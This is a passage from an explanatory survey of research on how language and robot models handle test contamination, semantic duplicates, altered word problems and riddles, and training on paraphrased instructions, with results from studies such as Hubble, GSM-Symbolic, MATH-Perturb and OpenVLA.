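The number of exposures can't be the whole explanation, because some Hubble questions appeared far more often than those in the fine-tuning studies. But they made up a much smaller share of the training data. All the inserted texts together were 0.08% of Hubble's tokens, whereas the fine-tuning studies trained on little else. Wei and colleagues found that the models memorised exact copies less well when the same number of copies was spread across 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

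Exposure also mattered in Park and colleagues' work. They mixed the exact RealWorldQA questions into 665,000 other training examples and trained a model for one pass. Its accuracy was 51.8%, against 52.1% for the clean model.

The Hubble models learned the biographies but failed on the test questions. Both were scattered through the same data, so dilution does not explain the difference. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too few to teach a task and leads only to memorisation.

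Another conjecture is that the Hubble models could not yet answer multiple-choice questions. MMLU requires the letter of the right option, and an uncontaminated Hubble model of the same size and training length scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 2 7B scored 45% before Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it. A Hubble model may have stored something about a question without being able to use it to choose the right letter. The biography test required the detail itself, and Sander and colleagues scored the wording of each answer.

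Results on WinoGrande give this idea some support. The Hubble models' accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of questions fell as the number of exact multiple-choice copies in their training data rose. The experiments on facts are also consistent with the idea, since Allen-Zhu and Li's model could not answer questions about the biographies it was trained on until it had also been trained on questions.

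An uncontaminated 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54% on MMLU. Repeating the paraphrase experiment with that many tokens would show whether the missing skill was the obstacle, although the paraphrases would also make up a smaller share of the training data.

### Why filters miss reworded questions

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by looking for shared strings. GPT-3's filter looked for 13 consecutive words in common, and GPT-4's for 50 consecutive characters. Yang and colleagues found that a filter for ten consecutive words caught none of their reworded questions, partly because their program rewrote a question again whenever such a filter caught it.

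In other, more informative comparisons, they scored each method on 100 matching and 100 random pairs per subject, using a measure that combines missed matches and false alarms (1 is perfect). A filter based on meaning vectors scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on reworded English questions, but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. A method that used such vectors to find candidates and GPT-4 to judge them scored at least 0.94 on both.

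With this method, Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, though nobody had set out to copy the benchmark. There was also overlap between the training and test sets of the MATH benchmark. The test set includes a question about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training set includes the same question with "divisible by 11" instead.

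### Semantic duplicates in a real corpus

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study the same problem with a broader definition. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if its wording differs from a test item's but it teaches how to solve that test item, and they call the presence of such duplicates in the training data soft contamination.

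Researchers searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, a fully open model, and all of its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. For each test problem, they used embeddings to find the training texts closest in meaning, and a Gemini model judged up to 100 candidates from each of five data sets. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed some true duplicates. Compared with their own labels, the judge missed 30% of CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

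False alarms, by contrast, can inflate the number of problems that appear to have duplicates. Each problem has hundreds of candidates, so even a low error rate can produce a false match. This has little effect on the MBPP result, because about 40% of its closest matches were duplicates, while the judge wrongly accepted only about 5% of non-duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Only 1,150 of the roughly 234,000 candidate pairs, or about 0.5%, were confirmed as duplicates, and the hand-labelled sample was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of that size. The second judge should have removed some of these errors.

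Paraphrases in the same language made up only 19% of the MBPP duplicates and 10% of the CodeForces duplicates. The largest group, at 43% and 63% respectively, had a different problem statement but the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The problem counted as its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the solver sees that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1.

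Other MBPP tasks are so basic that any large collection of code would contain them. One is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match is a one-line function in another programming language. For tasks like this, there is little difference between contamination and learning to program.

Standard filters removed few of these duplicates. The best single method, the 50-character match used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods combined removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, which had probably removed many of the pairs that such methods can catch. Filters can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

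### Training on half a benchmark

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems in both. If scores rise only on the half whose duplicates were used in training, the model has probably memorised answers. If scores rise on both halves but not on a related benchmark, they call the result shallow generalization.

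The duplicates took a different form for each benchmark. MuSR is a set of long stories that test reasoning, and the study used its 250 murder mysteries. Each mystery has two suspects and follows an outline of the evidence. One kind of duplicate was a new story based on the same outline. For ZebraLogic, the researchers paraphrased the puzzles, and in some versions also shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote new solutions. The last column of the table gives accuracy on a related benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

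| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | New stories, same outlines | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
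| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased, shuffled, new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The MuSR results fit the idea of shallow generalization best. Both halves improved by about 20 points, so the model had not merely memorised who committed each murder. Training on new stories gave no measurable gain over training on exact copies, perhaps because 125 mysteries built in the same way already varied enough.

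The flat score on TrueDetective is weak evidence that the skill was narrow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before fine-tuning, and guessing gives about 24%. A model that starts near chance may show no improvement even if its reasoning has improved somewhat.

The source of the MuSR gain is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 92% on these mysteries, wrote the step-by-step solutions that Olmo 3 trained on. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, accuracy after training on exact copies was 82.5% instead of 87.1%, so Olmo 3 was also learning from a better solver. The row for similar texts is meant to control for topic. But if those texts kept their own answers, it does not separate the effect of the mysteries from that of Opus's solutions.

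The results differed on ZebraLogic, the only benchmark with a training set of plain paraphrases. Training on these paraphrases raised accuracy on the trained half by just 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score, while exact copies raised it by 11.5 points. Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too different from the test. Olmo 3 had also already been trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, so it had already seen many problems in the "other half".

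MBPP breaks the pattern in another way. Training on exact copies raised scores almost only on the trained half, which looks like memorisation. Training on reworded tasks with new solutions raised scores on both halves by similar amounts, as one would hope from paraphrase augmentation, although the 7-point gain on the untrained half is only about twice the standard error of either score. It also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, so this was not shallow generalization by the study's own definition. The model may have become somewhat better at writing short Python programs in general. Because the solutions changed along with the task descriptions, the result does not show the effect of rewording alone.

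### A more realistic dose

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate a more realistic rate of duplicates. For a given problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, which is 4 in every 10,000 training texts. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replacing 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A clean run kept all the ordinary examples, and a third run used exact copies instead of the duplicates.

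The table gives accuracy after ten passes over the data.

| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

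On the half without duplicates, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points above the clean ones. For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap arose because the clean model got worse. Its accuracy fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten, while the contaminated model's rose from 56.5% to 62.4%. The Qwen results are stronger because the clean Qwen models improved over the same period. The contaminated Qwen3.5 model already led the clean one by almost 13 points after five passes.

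Qwen models trained on exact copies of half the mysteries memorised that half almost perfectly, while those trained on varied versions memorised it less well. On the other half, which the models had not seen in training, the two kinds of training gave statistically indistinguishable results.

The amount of duplication in the experiment is realistic for one problem but perhaps not for a whole benchmark. The 500 duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, and the models saw each one ten times. In real data, one text can duplicate several simple MBPP tasks at once, so the total share of duplicates is probably lower than the rate per problem suggests. The search also found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows how this much duplication would affect MuSR scores, but not that published MuSR scores are inflated by 10 points.

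### Is broad coverage enough?

One reply is that this matters little to users, because a model trained on examples of every common task will be useful even if it generalises only a short distance from them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that building such a model is a legitimate aim, but answer that developers should then say openly that their tests no longer measure performance on unfamiliar problems, and that filling in between known examples may not be equivalent to handling new kinds of problem.

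The reply is convincing for MBPP, because someone who needs a function to pick out even numbers has no reason to care that the model saw a hundred similar functions, and the gain carried over to another programming test. It is less convincing for MuSR. Few people need a model to solve artificial murder mysteries, so a high score matters mainly as a sign of reasoning that works elsewhere. It is still unclear whether the MuSR gain would carry over to other reasoning, because TrueDetective was too hard to provide useful evidence. The experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof that larger models' abilities are illusory.

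Contamination may matter less for comparing models than for judging any one of them. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their answers to original, paraphrased and newly generated questions. The ranking on original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on paraphrases and at 0.972 with the ranking on new questions. But new questions of the same kind can't expose shallow generalization, because a model that has learned the benchmark's own patterns will do well on them too. To detect shallow generalization, a tester needs a related benchmark of a different kind, on which the model already scores well above chance.

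## Problem templates and altered problems

Many school word problems share a problem template, a fixed structure in which only the names, numbers or story change. A model has learned the template if it can recognise that a problem fits it, pick out the numbers and run a stored procedure on them. One such problem is "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?" With $a$ trays, $b$ rolls on each and $c$ rolls sold, the procedure is $ab - c$, which gives 18.

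The table shows four ways to edit the problem. The last column assumes that the model fits every number it finds into the procedure.

| Edit | New version | Correct answer | Stored procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "Six trays hold eight rolls apiece. After thirty are sold, how many remain?" | 18 | 18 |
| New numbers | 7 trays with 9 rolls each, 40 sold | 23 | 23 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Five of the rolls are slightly smaller than the others." | 18 | 13 |
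| Changed condition | The baker "sells all but 30 rolls" | 30 | 18 |

A model that has learned only the template can use its stored procedure to solve the problem when it is reworded or given new numbers, so only the versions with the irrelevant sentence and the changed condition can show whether the model has learned more. A model that answers 18 to the last version is over-invariant, because it keeps the old answer after the meaning has changed.

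A template is still useful knowledge, because a model can use it to solve many problems it has never seen. The template causes errors only when the model applies it without checking that it fits the problem.

### New problems and new numbers

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of the school-level benchmark GSM8K. The new problems matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people saw one new problem among four old ones, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

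Some models, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on GSM8K. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers. But GSM1k closely resembles GSM8K, and a template learned from one would often work on the other.

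Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) varied the problems more systematically in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with extra clauses that add steps to the solution, and versions with a statement that looks relevant but does not affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
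|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The effect of new names and numbers is the least certain of these results. Each template has only one original, so each score in the first column is based on 100 answers. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 3.4 points. Gemma's 8-point drop is therefore hard to dismiss, but o1-preview's 3-point drop could easily be chance. Some of the published scores may also be wrong. The base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B models have identical scores on the new versions, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points.

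Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original problems as exact when they tested for significance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but they do not share those assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the analysis accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

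A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is unaffected, particularly with only 100 original problems. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average, so eight positive results probably include some real drops. Długosz and colleagues make a better case that the drops have more than one cause. Phi-2, a small model, was no longer sensitive to the new versions when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not calculate reliably with larger numbers. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except learned patterns.

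Writing programs does not always help. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that relied on code performed worst when names and numbers were changed. The paper's explanation is that the model already did school arithmetic reliably in words, while a mistake in translating the problem into code made the computer solve the wrong problem.

### Irrelevant statements

The drops after an irrelevant statement are far too big to be chance, so they need a different explanation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

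Another explanation is that the models treated the statement as if it had been included for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with irrelevant statements were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the 2024 study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each statement was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of the problems. For example, it rejected a statement that an item had been on sale at another price last month. On those 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

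This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but the filter may have removed too many cases. A language model that would misuse a statement may also judge it relevant, and the filter would then discard the cases that expose the error. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept about three times as many cases, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. But the two judges agreed only weakly, and both were language models.

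Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study, either. One problem lists the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, even though the current prices clearly apply.

### Edits that defeat the usual method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the changed condition directly. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and edited each in two ways. The simple edit, usually a new number, could still be solved by the original method. The hard edit was about as small but made that method fail. Both edits changed the answer.

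In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle. The second presenter is in the middle in a third of the possible arrangements of the three, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

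Simple edits had little effect on strong models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard edits. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models did worse on the hard versions.

The main objection is that the hard versions are harder, so a model that reasoned well about which method to use would still lose points. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors from each of two models on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying what the model remembered of the original. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that misapplied templates caused a substantial minority of the failures.

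They also gave models the original problem with its solution before asking the edited one. This helped nearly every model with the simple versions. With the hard versions, it helped models solve some problems and misled them on others, for a net gain of less than 5 points in most cases.

The same objection applies more strongly to *RIDE* (2025), which rewrites problems to make them harder. Scores fell for most models, including GPT-5, and the average drop was 22%. These drops are relative to the original score, so a small fall can produce a large percentage when that score is low. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 80% drop on one test was a fall from 16.7% to 3.3%.

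### Familiar riddles with new answers

Altered riddles avoid this objection because the edit makes the question easier. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The trick is that Sunday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain. The study used 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave each riddle to nine models ten times. One hundred people answered six riddles each.

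| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. Memorization seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. But memorization did not always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles nearly word for word as Claude Opus 4.6 did (43%) and still solved most of the altered ones.

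The test conditions probably made the models look worse. They had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used extended reasoning. It is also reasonable to expect a trick when someone asks "How is this possible?" about something perfectly ordinary. The grading allowed for some of this by accepting unintended answers that made sense, and people, who faced the same odd questions, mostly took them literally. (The comparison on genuine riddles is less fair to people, because the study excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle.)

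Models show a similar pattern on logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles in 149 ways, often making them trivial. The best of 11 models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions, for which they often repeated the standard solution. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, so the scores may be out of date.

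### Number edits and paraphrases of the same questions

Most studies test either reworded or altered problems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested both with the same questions. They used 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages and three Qwen models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. For each model and language, they selected the problems that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing out its reasoning. A model might solve these problems by remembering the answers.

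They then made two edited versions of each problem. In one, they changed a single number so that the old answer should be wrong, and in the other, they reworded and reordered the text. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Language | Reasoning written out? | Old answer returned after number edit | Correct after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 32% | 81% |
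| English | Yes | 20% | 99% |
| Swahili | No | 37% | 83% |
| Swahili | Yes | 22% | 92% |

With written reasoning, the model solved nearly all the English paraphrases and usually did not repeat the old answer when a number changed. It still gave the old answer for 20% of the English number edits, but half of these may not be errors, because about 10% of the number edits accidentally left the answer the same. The results are also based on ten attempts per question, so a model could return the old answer occasionally without doing so consistently.

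There is little sign here that the model depended on exact wording or remembered most of the answers. The evidence is weaker for answers given without written reasoning, because the old answer still appeared for about a third of English questions. The study doesn't report how often the models found the new correct answer, and a model can avoid the old answer and still be wrong. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model reasoned or applied a memorized template, since a template can also handle new numbers and new wording.

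### Training on rewritten problems

Rewording a model's training problems is unlikely to be enough to stop it from relying on the template. MetaMath, a 2023 project, fine-tuned models on a set of problems expanded by rewording and other kinds of rewriting. Huang and colleagues tested one of these models, among others, on 279 problems that came partly from MATH's training set, which many developers use, and partly from its test set. Strong models did about equally well on both groups, so if a model does much better on the problems from the training set, that suggests it gained something from training on them.

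| Model | Source of the problem | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | Training set | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath 13B | Test set | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Mathstral 7B | Training set | 43.3% | 42.1% | 16.5% |
| Mathstral 7B | Test set | 27.0% | 27.8% | 12.2% |

MetaMath did 27 points better on problems from its training set, but this advantage disappeared entirely when the problems were edited in ways that kept the solution method the same. For most of these problems, it seems to have memorized particular solutions without learning even the template. Training on reworded copies had not prevented this. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewording, because MetaMath's data mixed several kinds of rewriting. The problems were also the hardest in the collection, and a 2023 model may have been too weak to learn their methods.

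Mathstral's scores look more like those of a model that has learned templates. Its advantage on the training problems remained after simple edits (42% against 28%) but shrank to 4 points after hard edits. Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable because both scores were so low.

Training on many versions of a template can have the same limit. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems generated from 50 templates that each had one extra clause. The model became slightly better at new templates with one extra clause and worse at templates with two.

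Developers can instead change the structure of the problem. *Question Begets Question* (2026) describes five ways to do this while keeping the mathematical skill the same, and requires every new problem to have a different answer from its parent. One way is to turn the problem around, so the baker's problem would become: "A baker fills 6 trays equally, sells 30 rolls and has 18 left. How many rolls were on each tray?" Another is to let a fixed value vary and choose a case in which the same principle works differently. Because the answer changes, these methods are no longer paraphrase augmentation.

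Such problems plausibly teach more than rewordings do, since a single stored procedure cannot solve both the parent and the reversed version. A direct test would write equal numbers of rewordings and structural variants of the same problems, train a model on each set, and compare the models on altered problems. No one seems to have run this test yet. Spiesberger and colleagues came closest with their ZebraLogic puzzles, but even their most heavily altered versions left the logic of each puzzle unchanged.

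### Do models only match templates?

Mirzadeh and colleagues went beyond their test results and hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and stressed novelty because it rules out remembered solutions.

By that definition, solving a long-open mathematical problem is a good test, because there is no existing proof to remember and mathematicians have no procedure for finding one. An AI system that solves such a problem cannot have recognised it and run a stored procedure, so any such proof refutes the idea that AI systems can only match templates.

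A defender of the hypothesis could reply that such a system only combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. That may be true, and it is also true of most human proofs, but a defender who makes this reply has given up the original claim.

However, a proof by one system does not show what a different model has learned from a narrow set of examples. Even a capable model may give a familiar answer to a question that only looks familiar. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost no accuracy when clearly irrelevant statements were added, but it missed about two thirds of the altered riddles. A developer who trains a model on thousands of versions of the baker's problem still has to test it on a version where the baker sells all but 30 rolls.

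## Training a model to ignore wording

A developer who finds that rewording changes a model's answers can train the model on reworded prompts and test it again. If its answers then change less often, paraphrase augmentation may have worked, but there are other explanations. The test may have reused paraphrases from training, so that the model only had to remember more strings. The extra training may have helped even without paraphrases. Or the model may have learned to rely less on the prompt as a whole, which would make its answers less sensitive to content as well as wording.

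A convincing experiment tests the model on paraphrases that never appeared in training. It compares the augmented model with a control trained on the same examples for the same number of steps, but without rewording. It also checks that the model still uses its input, for example by giving it the wrong instruction. A 2022 comparison of twelve augmentation methods found little benefit, but it predates the widespread use of large language models to write paraphrases.

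### Reworded instructions for robots

The experiments that best meet these demands come from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a robot. Many are language models fine-tuned to produce actions. OpenVLA, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2 that outputs actions as tokens. The robot either completes the task or fails, so researchers don't have to judge whether two free-text replies agree.

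Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with one fixed instruction per task. In the LIBERO-Spatial suite, the scene contains two black bowls, and the ten instructions differ only in how they identify the right one. A rewording might begin with "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl" instead of the command to pick up the bowl.

The researchers trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on its own demonstrations, replacing each instruction with one of 21 paraphrases. The control used the same demonstrations and number of steps but kept the original instructions. The table shows the share of 250 attempts that succeeded.

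| Version of OpenVLA | Original instruction | Paraphrase used in augmentation | Held-out paraphrase | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Control, original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | – |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |

Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the untouched model's score by 38 points and the control's by 32. After augmentation, the model scored 2 points higher with paraphrases than with the original instruction, a difference well within chance. A second training run gave nearly the same result, with paraphrases lowering the augmented model's score by 2 points and the control's by 37.

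The held-out paraphrases were more conversational, with polite phrases and filler words. The control's score dropped 26 points on them, while the augmented model's did not drop measurably. This is good evidence that the training transfers to new wording, though a language model from the same vendor wrote both sets of paraphrases. Paraphrases by ordinary users would be a harder test.

Before further training, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 15 points, typing errors and odd capitals by 29, and changes to sentence structure by 48. After augmentation, typing errors still lowered scores by about 7 points, although this could be chance. They were the only kind of change in this comparison that the training paraphrases did not include.

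Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain the original 38-point drop, even though one author judged that 32% of the paraphrases changed the task. When Li and colleagues counted only the paraphrases this author had accepted, every drop stayed within its original margin of error. The faults may matter more in training, because if the training set had a similar share of them, the model was also learning to treat some changed tasks as the original.

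### Checking that the model still reads

To check that the model still used its instructions, Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task and recorded whether it completed the original one. A model that ignores instructions would succeed about as often as with the correct instruction. The augmented model succeeded only 2.8% of the time, so it had not become robust by ignoring its instructions.

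The same check changes the interpretation of results from a stronger model, OpenVLA-OFT. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered its score by only 1 to 2 points on two of the LIBERO suites. But when given the wrong instruction, it still completed the original task 74% of the time on one suite and 96% on the other. The scene alone was often enough to identify the task, so the model's apparent robustness to wording is weak evidence that it understood the instructions.

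LIBERO-Goal is a better test because its ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction identifies the goal. On this benchmark, paraphrasing the instructions lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate by 37 points. The drop was 4 points for the augmented model and 44 for the control. When given the wrong instruction, the augmented model never completed the original task. When given a paraphrase, it completed the right task 74% of the time, which a model that ignored its instructions could not do.

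On the same suite, augmentation raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on paraphrased instructions from 89.6% to 96.8%. Its success rate on the original instructions fell from 100% to 96.8%. The control's rate on these also fell, to 97.2%, so the further training probably caused most of that loss.

### Could the robot just try several wordings?

Another approach leaves the model unchanged, runs it on several wordings of the instruction, and executes the action closest overall to the others. This resembles taking a majority vote among a language model's answers. It failed for OpenVLA, which succeeded 53.2% of the time with three paraphrases, not clearly better than the 47.6% with a single paraphrase and far below the 85.6% with the original wording.

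Li and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two parts. Suppose that the action for wording $k$ is $a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is a correct action, $b_k$ is a systematic error caused by that wording, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error that averages zero and is independent across wordings. If the robot averages the actions for $K$ wordings, its expected squared error is

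$$\left\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

The second term shrinks as $K$ grows, but the first shrinks only if the systematic errors cancel, and they mostly did not for paraphrases unlike anything in training. Training on paraphrases reduces the systematic errors themselves. This training took about an hour and is done only once, while voting requires running the model several times at every step.

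### How many paraphrases are enough?

*In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of wordings. Its system gives the robot's model short descriptions of where the gripper and the relevant objects are. One version might give exact pixel positions, while another says the mug "lies lower-right, slightly farther on the table". A program turned each sentence back into positions and distances, and discarded the sentence if these did not match the originals.

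The researchers trained models with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 wordings of each description. With very few wordings, models came close to their highest success rate on the original instructions. Their success rate on reworded instructions kept improving until about 24 wordings, then levelled off. In a direct comparison, a model trained on a single wording succeeded 95.8% of the time with the original instructions and 77.2% with reworded ones. A model trained on varied wordings scored 97.4% and 94.6%.

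A developer who tested only the original wording would therefore stop adding variants much too early. But the number 24 may not apply elsewhere. The model was trained on varied descriptions but tested on varied instructions. It may have learned to handle varied language in general, or it may have used the descriptions to work out the task and relied less on the instruction. Testing it with wrong instructions would help show which explanation is right. The paper also gives LIBERO averages of 96.2%, 87.6% and 81.5% for what appears to be the same comparison model, so its exact figures call for some caution.

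The other robot studies used similar numbers of paraphrases, 21 per task for Li and colleagues and 20 for *CoTinyVLA*. Neither tried other numbers, except that *CoTinyVLA* also tested training without paraphrases. Its benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, changes seven aspects of each task, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the wording of the instruction. On the Spatial suite, removing the paraphrases from training reduced success with reworded instructions from 86.9% to 74.6%. Results for the other six kinds of change stayed almost the same.

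With about 340 test tasks of each kind, a 12.3-point drop is roughly four standard errors, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain it. However, each version had only one training run, and nobody checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. Rewording the instructions made the model more robust only to changes in wording.

Paraphrases did not solve the problem on every suite. After longer training, the full model succeeded with 96.4% of the reworded Spatial instructions but only 68.9% of those for long, multi-step tasks. OpenVLA-OFT+, a model about eight times larger, scored 94.8% on the long tasks.

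### Do the robot results apply to text models?

Unlike the robot models, a chat model has already learned from requests in many styles, so it is usually less sensitive to wording to begin with. The robot results should apply best to a text model fine-tuned on narrow data, such as facts in one sentence pattern or refusals in one style.

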